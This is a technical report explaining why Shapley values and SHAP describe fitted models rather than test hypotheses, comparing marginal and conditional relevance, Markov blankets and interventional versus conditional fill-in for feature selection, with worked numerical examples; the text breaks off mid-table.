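# Why Shapley values and SHAP describe rather than test, and what this means for feature selection

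## Background on Shapley values, SHAP and significance tests

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for dividing a machine-learning model's prediction among its inputs. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group produces among its members. Software usually shows the result as a bar chart with one bar per input, longest first. Many people read the chart as a list of the inputs that matter, so they keep the top ones and delete the rest. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) find this practice across many sciences and point out that it has no theoretical guarantee.

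Many medical studies use SHAP to select or rank variables. Salhi, Yazidi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning to Predict Metformin-Induced Vitamin B12 Deficiency*, trained a model on 205 patients to predict which diabetes patients on the drug metformin run short of vitamin B12. They started with 50 variables and kept the 36 whose average absolute SHAP value was above zero, on the ground that these had a "demonstrable predictive contribution". Their model was a collection of decision trees, where a variable scores exactly zero if no tree splits on it, so the rule in effect kept whichever variables the training run happened to use. Ji, Hu and Li (2026), in *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting the risk of in-hospital death*, cut a model for brain-injury patients from 17 variables to 11 by removing those with the lowest SHAP ranking first. In sepsis research,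 the review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* found 64 studies that reported some method of explanation. SHAP was the most common, and most of the studies used their method to rank variables after training the model.

A bar in a SHAP bar chart has no error rate. An input can also have a long bar even if it adds nothing to the other inputs. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other.

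### Features, coalitions and the Shapley formula

A feature is an input to a model, stored as a column in the data table, such as age or blood glucose. Training searches a large family of functions for one that predicts the outcome well on the training rows, and the resulting function is the fitted model. A different sample of patients would have produced a somewhat different function. Feature selection means choosing which columns to keep, sometimes because a laboratory test costs money and sometimes because a scientist wants to know which variables are related to the outcome. An attribution score is the amount of credit a method gives one feature for a prediction or for the model's accuracy.

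In 1953, Lloyd Shapley studied how to divide a total among the players who produced it together, given what each subset of players could have produced on its own. The survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) explains how this problem applies to features. The features are the players, and a coalition is a subset of features treated as known while the rest are treated as absent. A value function V assigns each coalition a number, such as the accuracy of a model restricted to those features or the expected prediction for a particular patient given only those features. The analyst chooses the value function, and the same formula returns different scores for different choices.

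When feature i joins a coalition S, the value changes by V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S). Call this the added contribution. With d features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of features in S. The weights look arbitrary until one imagines the features arriving one at a time in random order. There are d! possible orders. In |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! of them, exactly the members of S arrive before i, so the weight is the chance that i finds precisely S already there. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average added contribution over all orders of arrival. The number of coalitions doubles with each extra feature, which makes the exact sum expensive for all but small d.

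Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms together:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the value of all the features minus the value of none.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- **Null player:** a feature that adds nothing to any coalition scores zero.
- **Linearity:** if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

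The Shapley axioms are conditions for a fair division. None of them concerns sampling, so they can't be used to judge how much a score would change with new data. The null-player axiom guarantees a score of zero only to a feature that adds nothing to *every* coalition, including the empty one.

### A three-feature example

Suppose an outcome follows

Y = 2·X1 + X3 + noise

where each feature is standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) and the noise is independent of all three. X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.8, and X3 is independent of both. X2 does not appear in the equation. One can think of X1 as a good laboratory measurement and X2 as a rougher measurement of the same thing.

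The value function is the variance of Y that a coalition explains, meaning the variance of the best prediction of Y from the features in the coalition. With no features, the best prediction is a constant, which has variance 0. With X1 alone, it is 2·X1, which has variance 2² = 4. With X2 alone, the best prediction of X1 is 0.8·X2, so the best prediction of Y is 1.6·X2, which has variance 2.56. X3 alone explains 1. X2 adds no information about Y once X1 is known, so X1 and X2 together explain 4, the same as X1 alone. X3 is independent of the others and adds 1 to the variance explained by any coalition it joins.

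| Coalition | Variance of Y explained |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| X1 | 4 |
| X2 | 2.56 |
| X3 | 1 |
| X1, X2 | 4 |
| X1, X3 | 5 |
| X2, X3 | 3.56 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 5 |

With three features the weight is 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each single feature, and 1/3 for joining the other two together. In that order, the sums are:

- X1: 1/3 × (4 − 0) + 1/6 × (4 − 2.56) + 1/6 × (5 − 1) + 1/3 × (5 − 3.56) = 1.333 + 0.240 + 0.667 + 0.480 = **2.72**
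- X2: 1/3 × (2.56 − 0) + 1/6 × (4 − 4) + 1/6 × (3.56 − 1) + 1/3 × (5 − 5) = 0.853 + 0 + 0.427 + 0 = **1.28**
- X3: 1/3 × (1 − 0) + 1/6 × (5 − 4) + 1/6 × (3.56 − 2.56) + 1/3 × (5 − 4) = 0.333 + 0.167 + 0.167 + 0.333 = **1.00**

The three scores sum to 5, as the efficiency property requires. X2 adds 2.56 in the half of the orderings where it comes before X1 and nothing in the other half, so its average contribution is 1.28.

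So X2 outranks X3. The top two features in this ranking, X1 and X2, together explain 4, while X1 and X3 explain the full 5. Sampling error plays no part in this, because all the numbers are exact population quantities.

The pattern is general. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, considered an output equal to X1 and a second input, X2, whose correlation with X1 is ρ. They found that X1 receives a share of 1 − ρ²/2 and X2 receives ρ²/2. Multiplying these shares by 4 at ρ = 0.8 gives the 2.72 and 1.28 above. They were arguing for Shapley values and regard this sharing as sensible, because if two inputs determine each other exactly, the output is as much a function of one as of the other, and equal credit seems right. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, call the same behaviour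 a serious issue. In one of their examples, a feature with a coefficient of 0.001 receives about 20% of the credit because it has a correlation of 0.9 with a feature whose coefficient is 1. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about what the score is for, and someone who wants to know which columns to drop has good reason to side with Cho and Joseph.

### SHAP, mean absolute SHAP and SAGE

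Statisticians applied the formula to regression models long before machine learning adopted it. Owen and Prieur recount that a measure from 1980 split a regression's R², the share of variance it explains, among the predictors by averaging over all orders of adding them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the formula to single predictions. It showed that six existing explanation methods all describe a prediction as a sum of one term per feature, and that among methods of this form, only Shapley values satisfy a short list of desirable properties.

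A SHAP value is the Shapley value of one feature for one prediction of one fitted model. The value function is the model's expected prediction given only the coalition's feature values for that row. It equals the average prediction, or base value, when no feature values are known, and the actual prediction when all of them are. The SHAP values for the row add up to the actual prediction minus the base value. Each can be positive or negative, since a feature can raise or lower the prediction.

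Suppose training recovers the three-feature example perfectly, so the fitted model is 2·X1 + X3 and the base value is 0. For a row with X3 = −0.5, the SHAP value of X3 is −0.5, because learning X3 lowers the expected prediction by 0.5 regardless of which other features are known. The SHAP values of X1 and X2 depend on whether the method samples absent features in a way that preserves their correlation with the known ones or ignores it.

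Ranking features requires one number per feature, but a plain average of SHAP values doesn't work because positive and negative values cancel; for X3 they average to zero. The usual solution is to average the absolute values, which gives the mean absolute SHAP. For X3 this is about 0.80, the average distance of a standard normal variable from zero. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) were early users of this score and gave a decent argument for it in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. They built two small decision trees that predict a risk from fever and cough, with an extra effect of cough in the second. Two popular scores for trees, based on the loss reduction from each split and on the number of splits, failed to rank cough above fever in the second tree. Mean absolute SHAP ranked them correctly, as did permutation importance, which shuffles a column and measures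 how much the model's error grows.

The bar chart became a standard display with *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), which lists greater power to detect true dependencies among the chart's benefits. The paper also shows a risk in removing features with short bars. In its mortality model, built on 14,407 people, some medical measurements had little effect on most predictions but a very large effect on a few, so a feature near the bottom of the chart could still be decisive for particular patients.

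Once a model has been trained, calculating mean absolute SHAP also does not use the true outcomes. The score measures how far a feature moves the predictions, even if it moves them in the wrong direction. Salhi and colleagues took their scores from a first model whose AUC on 52 held-out patients was 0.649. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The bars accurately describe this model, which is rather weak.

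*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduces SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), a score that again uses the outcomes. SAGE applies the Shapley formula to accuracy over a whole dataset. The value of a coalition is the loss, or average prediction error, of always predicting the mean, minus the loss when the model has access to the coalition's features. If the loss is squared error and the model is the best possible one, this value is the variance explained. The 2.72, 1.28 and 1.00 in the three-feature example are therefore the SAGE values of the best possible model, and X2 still gets 1.28 even though it looks irrelevant.

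To test SAGE, Covert and colleagues drew several thousand random subsets of features from each of five datasets, retrained a model on every subset, and checked whether the summed scores of the included features tracked the model's performance. The correlation was above 0.98 for two business datasets, 0.86 for a breast-cancer dataset and 0.49 for images of handwritten digits. These results are respectable evidence that SAGE reflects predictive power in a broad sense, but they give little evidence that this is due to the Shapley averaging, because the correlations for permutation importance were within about 0.003 of SAGE's on all five datasets. The test also used random subsets, whereas someone selecting features usually has to decide whether to drop one particular feature and keep the rest.

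### The vocabulary of significance tests

Statistical testing treats a dataset as one sample from a larger population, where another sample would have given different numbers. If a researcher measures a blood marker and an outcome in 100 patients and finds a correlation of 0.25, the marker might still be unrelated to the outcome in the population.

The null hypothesis is the claim being tested, here that the correlation in the whole population is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For this sample it is about 0.012, which means that if we shuffled the outcome column many times, roughly 12 shuffles in 1,000 would produce a correlation of 0.25 or more in either direction. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

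A common rule is to reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below 0.05. When the null hypothesis is true, this rule still rejects it 5% of the time, which is called a type I error. Power is the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is false. With 100 patients, power is about 71% if the true correlation is 0.25 and about 17% if it is 0.1. Small studies therefore mostly miss weak but real effects, so a failure to reject is a poor reason to delete a feature.

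A confidence interval gives a range of values rather than a yes-or-no result. The 95% interval for this marker's correlation runs from about 0.06 to 0.43. If we drew many samples and computed an interval from each in the same way, 95% of the intervals would contain the true correlation.

Feature selection usually involves testing many features at once, so the 5% chance of selecting each null feature adds up. Suppose the researcher tests 50 markers, of which 40 have no correlation with the outcome and 10 have a true correlation of 0.25. At the 0.05 threshold, we expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 false selections and about 7 correct ones, so around 22% of the selected markers have no correlation with the outcome. The false discovery rate is the expected share of null features among those selected.

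A null feature is one for which the null hypothesis is true, so the term only has meaning relative to a stated hypothesis. In the three-feature example, the hypothesis that X2 has no correlation with Y is false, and a test on a large sample will reject it. But X2 is uninformative about Y once X1 and X3 are known, so a valid p-value for the first hypothesis would not help anyone decide whether to drop X2.

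### Descriptive and inferential statements

A descriptive number summarises one fitted model or one dataset, while an inferential number supports a claim about the population, with a stated error rate. The distinction matters most for flexible models, which can fit chance patterns in the training sample. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (2026) states that a high Shapley score may reflect noise in the data rather than an effect in the population.

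In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) distinguish SHAP for a fitted model from SHAP for the true, unknown regression function, which is the average outcome at each combination of feature values. Even though the second quantity belongs to the population, an analyst still estimates it from a sample, and the estimate remains a description until someone works out how much it varies from sample to sample.

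The B12 study has a statement of each kind about the same feature, HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar:

- **Descriptive:** HbA1c had the largest mean absolute SHAP, 1.052, of the 50 variables in the first model that Salhi and colleagues fitted to their 205 training patients.
- **Inferential:** In the population from which the study drew its 257 patients, HbA1c differs between people with and without B12 deficiency (p < 0.05).

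The descriptive sentence would stay true even if HbA1c proved useless at the next hospital. The inferential sentence could be false, and the threshold limits how often such a test finds a difference when none exists. It also concerns HbA1c alone, not whether HbA1c improves the model's predictions when fasting glucose is already included. SHAP and significance tests can also disagree. The DN4, a nerve-pain questionnaire, ranked third by SHAP at 0.663, but the study does not name it among the variables with a significant difference. A score of 0.663 could arise because the DN4 is useful in combination with other variables or because the model fitted noise.

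## Deciding which kind of relevance the selection needs

Before dropping columns, an analyst has to decide what would make a column worth keeping. In the three-feature example, X2 predicts Y fairly well by itself but adds no predictive information once X1 is known. Whether to keep X2 depends on the purpose of the selection, so the analyst can't decide by collecting more data.

A feature has marginal relevance if it is statistically dependent on the outcome when considered alone, so that learning its value changes the probabilities of the outcome. It has conditional relevance if it is still informative about the outcome once we know all the other features. In symbols, feature X_j has

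- marginal relevance if P(Y | X_j) differs from P(Y)
- conditional relevance if P(Y | all features) differs from P(Y | all features except X_j)

Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which markers are associated with the disease, which is a question about marginal relevance, or whether the best possible prediction needs a certain marker, which is a question about conditional relevance. A narrower question about conditional relevance is whether a few particular markers, perhaps the cheap ones, could replace an expensive one. Ewald and colleagues stress that no importance score can answer more than one of these questions.

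### Neither kind implies the other

A redundant proxy such as X2 has only marginal relevance. The exclusive-or is the standard example of the reverse. Toss two fair coins, record each as 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. Someone who sees only one of the coins has a 50% chance of guessing Y, but someone who sees both knows Y exactly. Each coin therefore has conditional relevance but no marginal relevance, and an analyst who tests each column separately against the outcome would discard both.

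Shapley values do well here because they average over coalitions. Y has a variance of 0.25. Neither coin explains any of it alone, but together they explain all of it, so each coin scores 0.125.

Exact exclusive-ors are rare in practice, but a similar pattern is common in medicine. Suppose a serious disease and the common cold both cause fever but occur independently, so that knowing only whether a patient has a cold doesn't help predict the disease. Among patients with a fever, though, those with a cold are less likely to have the disease, because the cold accounts for the fever. A model that includes fever will therefore predict the disease better if it also includes the cold.

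### Strong relevance, weak relevance and the Markov blanket

A column of pure random noise has no conditional relevance, and neither does X2, yet the two are plainly different. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, separated such cases by defining two degrees of relevance:

- A feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes the best possible predictor worse. This is the same as conditional relevance.
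- A feature is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but improves the best possible predictor for some subset of the other features.
- All remaining features are irrelevant.

Their example has five binary features. Y is the exclusive-or of X1 and X2, X4 is always the opposite of X2, and X5 is always the opposite of X3. X1 is strongly relevant, X2 and X4 are weakly relevant because either can replace the other, and X3 and X5 are irrelevant. In this report's three-feature example, X1 and X3 are strongly relevant and X2 is weakly relevant.

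When the value function is the variance explained by the best possible prediction, adding a feature never lowers it, because extra information cannot make the best possible prediction worse. A feature's Shapley value is then an average of non-negative contributions, which is zero only if all of them are zero. The population Shapley value is therefore positive for every feature that improves the prediction in some coalition and zero for the rest. Strongly and weakly relevant features both get positive values, so a nonzero value can't separate X2 from X3.

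Conditional relevance and variance explained differ in one small way. Suppose Y is normally distributed with mean X1 and variance X2, where the two features are independent. X2 has conditional relevance because it determines Y's spread, but it doesn't change the expected value of Y, so it adds nothing to the variance explained. An analyst who only needs a point prediction can drop X2, but predicting a range of likely outcomes requires it.

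The Markov blanket of Y, which many papers call the Markov boundary, is the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative about Y. In the three-feature example, it is X1 and X3. In a diagram of the variables with arrows from causes to effects, the blanket normally consists of Y's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The cold is in the disease's blanket because it is another direct cause of fever.

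Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, prove that the blanket is the unique smallest set that predicts as well as all the features together. The proof assumes that the data have exactly the independences that the diagram implies, with none arising by coincidence, and that the features can vary separately, which rules out exact copies. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, similarly assume that no feature is an exact function of the others. The blanket is then the set of conditionally relevant features.

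### Why keeping the top-ranked features can fail

The table shows how much of the variance of Y each feature in the three-feature example explains alone, how much it adds to what the other two explain, and its Shapley value.

| Feature | Explained alone | Added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 4 | 1.44 | 2.72 |
| X2 | 2.56 | 0 | 1.28 |
| X3 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The variance a feature explains alone measures its marginal relevance, and the variance it adds when it enters last measures its conditional relevance. Each Shapley value in the table is exactly halfway between the two because only X1 and X2 overlap, and each comes before the other in half of the orders. When more features overlap, the Shapley value also depends on how much variance the feature adds to coalitions that contain some but not all of the other features.

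Keeping the top two features by Shapley value therefore gives X1 and X2, which together explain only 4 units of variance, while X1 and X3 explain 5. Ranking features by the variance each explains on its own leads to the same mistake, but ranking them by the variance each adds when included last gives the right pair.

Using a cutoff instead of a fixed number of features doesn't help, since any cutoff low enough to keep X3 also keeps X2. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (Tripathi, Hemachandra and Trivedi, 2020) proposes such a cutoff for classification. The rule keeps a feature if its Shapley value exceeds an equal share of the error made without any features. For squared error in the three-feature example, if the noise has variance 1, the error without features is 6 and an equal share is 2, so the rule keeps only X1.

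By Owen and Prieur's formula, if X1 has coefficient β, a proxy whose correlation with X1 is ρ scores β²ρ²/2, while an independent feature with coefficient c scores c². The proxy outranks the independent feature whenever β²ρ²/2 exceeds c². With β = 2 and c = 1, as in the example, this happens once the correlation passes about 0.71. Keeping only the top two features then drops the independent one and loses c²/(β² + c²) of the explainable variance. The loss is 20% in the example, and it can approach one third when the proxy is almost perfect and c² is just below β²/2.

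Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, prove that if one feature by itself makes another uninformative, but not the reverse, the first has the larger Shapley value. So X2 can never outrank X1. The guarantee fails when it takes several features together to make the proxy redundant. In their example, A, B and C are independent, and the outcome T and a fourth feature S each equal A + B + C plus separate noise. A, B, C and the two noise terms all have equal variance. S adds no information about T once we know A, B and C, yet its Shapley value is 0.255, against 0.165 for each of A, B and C.

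The cost of trusting this ranking depends on how many features the analyst can keep. The values that Ma and Tourani list for each coalition give the following shares of variance explained:

| Features kept | With S | Without S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 25% |
| 2 | 58% | 50% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 75% |

If there is room for three features, S should be left out, but if there is room for only one or two, S is the best feature to have, even though it lies outside the Markov blanket. The blanket is the smallest set that loses no information about the target, so an analyst who has to use fewer features than it contains has a different problem to solve.

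Ma and Tourani also construct a case in which one feature outside the Markov blanket has a higher Shapley value than the features in the blanket combined. The blanket consists of two binary features, A and B. The outcome is usually 1 when they match and usually 0 when they differ. A third feature, C, nearly determines the values of both A and B. A or B alone predicts the outcome with 52.5% accuracy, C alone with about 82%, and A and B together with 90%. Adding C to A and B does not improve accuracy, but C's Shapley value is about 0.22, while those of A and B are 0.09 each.

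Averaging causes these errors. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the average of a feature's added contributions with the minimum. In the three-feature example the minimums are 1.44, 0 and 1, so the method correctly discards only X2. It assumes that a feature which adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. Both coins in the exclusive-or violate this assumption. Each adds nothing on its own, so its minimum is zero and the method would discard it. The common cold violates the assumption in the same way if fever is among the features. *MinShap* excludes both cases by assuming that the data contain no coincidental independences and that the outcome doesn't cause any of the features. The second condition is hard to meet in medical data, where many columns record symptoms.

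### The argument over what importance should mean

*Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) questions whether the Shapley axioms, a large part of the method's appeal, suit feature selection. It uses toy games in which the axioms can work against the analyst's goal. Suppose three passengers who live along one road share a taxi, and the fare is 3 to the first house, 7 to the second and 10 to the third. The value of a group is the fare to its farthest house. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6, which is a sensible way to split the bill. But the third passenger alone has a value of 10, the same as all three together. An analyst looking for the smallest group with the full value should pick that passenger and drop the other two, despite their positive Shapley values.

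The symmetry axiom requires equal scores for two identical columns, but the analyst wants to keep one and drop the other.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, add several objections. Most coalitions correspond to poor models that nobody would use, so it is unclear why a feature's importance should depend on them. There is also no obvious reason for importance to add up to a fixed total, especially when features interact. And a Shapley value of 7.2 has no direct meaning, while the variance a feature adds last is the amount of accuracy lost by dropping it. (This loss is the quantity behind LOCO, "leave one covariate out".)

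Their main complaint is that correlation distorts both measures. They consider Y = β·X1 + γ·X2 + … + γ·Xd + noise, where each feature has variance 1, and work out the importance of X1 in four cases:

| Case | Coefficients | Features | X1 added last | Shapley value of X1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only X1 has an effect (γ = 0) | independent | β² | β² |
| 2 | only X1 has an effect (γ = 0) | identical | 0 | β²/d |
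| 3 | X1 has no effect (β = 0) | independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | X1 has no effect (β = 0) | identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

The entry for case 4 follows from two axioms. When all the features are identical, Y is γ(d − 1) times their common value plus noise, so the explained variance is γ²(d − 1)². Efficiency requires the scores to add up to this total, and symmetry requires all d scores to be equal. (The 2023 preprint gives γ²d², which is too large.) With five features and γ = 1, X1 scores 3.2 even though its coefficient is zero.

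Verdinelli and Wasserman regard the Shapley value as misleadingly small in case 2, at least when there are many features, and misleadingly large in case 4. But the two cases can't be told apart, because when β equals γ(d − 1) they produce the same data and the two formulas give the same number. A score that depends only on the distribution of the data therefore can't be high in case 2 and zero in case 4. The criticism is fairer when features are very similar but not identical, because the coefficients are then well defined, though estimating them can take a lot of data.

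Verdinelli and Wasserman propose their own axioms. Importance should be zero exactly when the expected outcome does not depend on the feature, it should not be affected by correlations between features, and in a linear model it should equal the squared coefficient. In the three-feature example, this would give 4, 0 and 1. These numbers can be calculated by dividing the variance each feature explains when added last by the feature's own variance that the other features can't predict. For X1 this is 1.44/0.36 = 4. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend this measure, but warn that corrections for correlation introduce other kinds of bias. The score of 4 describes how strongly Y depends on X1, not how much explained variance the model would lose without X1, which is 1.44 if X2 stays in the model.

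Reyero Lobo and colleagues have a minimal axiom that requires only that a feature's importance be zero if and only if the feature has no conditional relevance. Researchers can choose how to score the other features. The group objects to a general ban on correlation effects because the right way to treat overlapping information depends on the goal. For example, the number of rooms and the floor area of a house carry much of the same information about its price, and someone who wants each feature's unique contribution has good reason to give both lower scores.

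Shapley values based on variance explained violate the minimal axiom. To show this, Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on only one of two features with a correlation of 0.6, and estimated SAGE values from 10,000 rows in each of 100 repetitions. The unused feature received clearly positive importance. The formula above predicts this, because it gives that feature ρ²/2, or 18%, of the credit. A larger sample would only make the estimate of that share more precise.

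Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, point out that measures of conditional relevance assign almost no importance to either of two highly correlated features, even if both predict the outcome well. A reader could conclude that neither has anything to do with the outcome. Shapley values share the credit instead, giving both features the same positive score. Owen and Prieur use the same intuition to defend equal credit for inputs that determine each other.

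This is a good argument about description, but it is weaker for one of the uses Williamson and Feng mention, which is helping hospital administrators decide which measurements to collect. An administrator who already collects one of two near-identical measurements should usually not pay for the other, however well it predicts on its own.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) distinguishes two goals in a way that both sides could probably accept. When the goal is to select features, acquire data or compress a dataset, shared information is redundant, and conditional measures are appropriate. When the goal is to understand which inputs carry the signal, a method may reasonably credit several correlated inputs, such as genes that work together in one biological pathway. Du and colleagues propose a new method for sharing credit and state that its scores do not measure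 a feature's additional usefulness for selection. It would help if more descriptions of Shapley-based scores included this caveat.

### When conditional relevance fails

Conditional relevance also has a serious weakness when features are redundant. If a dataset contains two exact copies of an important feature, each copy adds nothing to the other, so both score zero. An analyst who deletes every feature that scores zero then loses all the information the copies carried.

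If we add an exact copy of X1 to the three-feature example, the variance each feature explains when added last becomes 0 for X1, its copy and X2, and 1 for X3. Deleting the three features that score 0 leaves only X3, which explains 1 of the 5 units of variance. Shapley values avoid this loss, but selecting the top two features by Shapley value wastes a place on a duplicate. X1 and its copy score 1.57 each, ahead of X3 at 1.00 and X2 at 0.85.

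Exact copies are surprisingly easy to create. Kohavi and John describe the usual way of entering a category such as colour into a model, with one yes-or-no column per colour. With four colours, if three of the columns are "no", the fourth must be "yes". Each column is therefore redundant given the other three, and none has conditional relevance, even if colour is the best predictor in the dataset.

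Near-copies cause a milder form of the problem. If the correlation between X1 and X2 were 0.99 rather than 0.8, X1 would add only about 0.08 when it joins last, far less than X3, although X1 alone would still explain 4 of the 5 units. Dropping either X1 or X2 would be almost harmless as long as the other stayed, but dropping both would not be.

A conditional relevance score of zero means that a feature can be removed if all the others stay, but it doesn't show that two such features can be removed at once. An analyst can remove one feature and recompute the scores before removing another. In the dataset with the extra copy, deleting the copy raises the variance that X1 adds when it is included last from 0 back to 1.44. The analyst can also treat a group of near-copies as a single feature. Reyero Lobo and colleagues suggest filtering out repeated features or choosing one representative per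 group before measuring importance.

### Matching the goal to the kind of relevance

If the goal is the smallest set of features that predicts as well as the full set, the analyst needs conditional relevance, with copies handled as above. When in doubt, it is usually better to keep a feature, because wrongly dropping one can add much more error than wrongly keeping one. For ordinary linear regression, Wan and colleagues show that fitting p features on n rows adds an expected error of σ²p/(n − p − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise, provided that the set includes the whole blanket. With 100 rows and σ² = 1, keeping the useless X2 in the three-feature example adds about 0.01 to the expected error. Dropping X3 adds 1, and more data will not reduce that.

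The gain from using only the blanket depends on the type of model. Wan and colleagues simulated 3,450 prediction tasks with between 40 and 1,000 features and compared models trained on all the features with models trained on only the true blanket. Using the blanket reduced the median error by 35% for ridge regression, a linear method that uses every feature it receives, but by only 4% for XGBoost, a tree-based method that already ignores many useless features. These figures assume that the analyst knows the blanket. When Wan and colleagues estimated it from the data, the resulting sets rarely predicted better than the full set of features.

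The best set for a particular learning method can also differ from the blanket. Kohavi and John give the example of an outcome that is true when X3 is true or when X1 and X2 are both true. All three features are strongly relevant. But if the method can only join conditions with "and", its best model uses X3 alone and is right 87.5% of the time, and adding either of the other features makes it less accurate. An analyst who cares only about the accuracy of one method should compare the accuracy of candidate sets directly.

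A scientist may instead want every feature linked to the outcome, such as all the genes involved in a disease. A gene belongs on that list even if it is redundant. Marginal relevance is the natural starting point, and X2 belongs on the list. A search based on marginal relevance alone will miss features that matter only in combination, like the two coins, so the full target is every strongly or weakly relevant feature. This is the selection problem that Shapley importance fits best, because its population value is positive for exactly those features that improve the prediction in some coalition. However, estimated scores are rarely exactly zero, even for irrelevant features.

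Sometimes the question is whether to add one feature to a fixed set. If a clinic will measure blood pressure and glucose anyway, the value of a costly third test is what it adds to those two. That is a single term in the Shapley sum, and the analyst can estimate it directly without averaging over coalitions the clinic will never use.

Neither marginal nor conditional relevance shows whether a feature causes the outcome. SHAP's documentation warns, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, that revealing the correlations a model relies on does not make them causal. Fever has both kinds of relevance to the disease that produces it, but lowering the fever does not cure the disease. A cause can also lack conditional relevance. Zheng and Raskutti analyse a chain in which X1 affects X2, X2 affects X3, and X3 affects Y. Once we know X3, X1 and X2 add no information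 about Y, so a selection based on conditional relevance drops them, even though changing X1 would still change Y.

Shapley values don't resolve this either. In the chain they are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, so all three causes get some credit. But in Ma and Tourani's example with four features, the highest score went to S, which has no effect on the outcome. To find out which features to change to alter the outcome, a researcher needs an experiment or explicit assumptions about what causes what.

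## Choosing how absent features are filled in

The Shapley formula needs a value for every coalition, including those with most features absent, but a fitted model accepts only complete rows. SHAP programs therefore fill in the absent features with values from other rows, run the model, and average the predictions over many draws. The two main rules for choosing these values can give the same feature very different scores.

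### The two rules

Let f be the fitted model and x_S the values that the features in coalition S have in the row we want to explain. X_rest stands for the absent features, which vary at random. Interventional fill-in gives the coalition the value

V(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where X_rest follows its usual distribution whatever the values in x_S are. In practice, the program picks a random row from a background dataset, overwrites the features in S with x_S, and records the prediction for this hybrid row. Conditional fill-in uses

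V(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

which is the average prediction among rows whose features in S have the values x_S. The absent features then only take values that occur together with the known ones.

Suppose the model is f = 2·x1 + x3, as in the three-feature example, and the row is x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5, x3 = −0.5. The prediction is 1.5 and the base value is 0. If we know only X2, interventional fill-in draws X1 and X3 without regard to its value. Both average zero, so V = 0. Under conditional fill-in, rows with X2 = 0.5 have an average X1 of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so V = 0.8. Once X1 is known, X2 adds nothing under either rule. X2 comes before X1 in half of the orders, so its SHAP value is 0 under interventional fill-in and 0.4 under conditional fill-in.

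| Feature | SHAP value, interventional | SHAP value, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| X3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both columns add up to 1.5.

Many papers call the interventional version "marginal SHAP" because it draws the absent features from their marginal distribution, meaning their distribution when nothing else is known. This use of "marginal" is unrelated to marginal relevance, and in this example the names are misleading. X2 has marginal relevance but no conditional relevance, yet its value is zero under marginal SHAP and nonzero under conditional SHAP (which some papers call "observational").

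The default rule depends on the software. Since version 0.47, the tree explainer in SHAP has used interventional fill-in if the analyst supplies a background dataset. Otherwise it follows the branches of the trees and weights them by the number of training rows that went down each one, which is a rough form of conditional fill-in. The tree explainer in shapiq, another package for Shapley values, follows the branches by default. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, uses interventional fill-in. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula and offered the interventional one as an approximation, so a study that reports only "SHAP values" could have used either. Conditional fill-in is less common largely because it requires estimating, for every coalition, how the absent features are distributed given the present ones.

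### Credit for a feature the model ignores

We can compare the rules over a whole population by averaging the squares of the SHAP values. Squares are more convenient here than absolute values because their averages are on the same scale as variances. In a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. For f = 2·x1 + x3, the interventional values are 2·X1 for X1, 0 for X2 and X3 for X3, and their mean squares are 4, 0 and 1. The conditional SHAP values are 2·X1 − 0.8·X2 for X1, 0.8·X2 for X2, and X3 for X3.

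| Feature | Mean squared SHAP, interventional | Mean squared SHAP, conditional | SAGE, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
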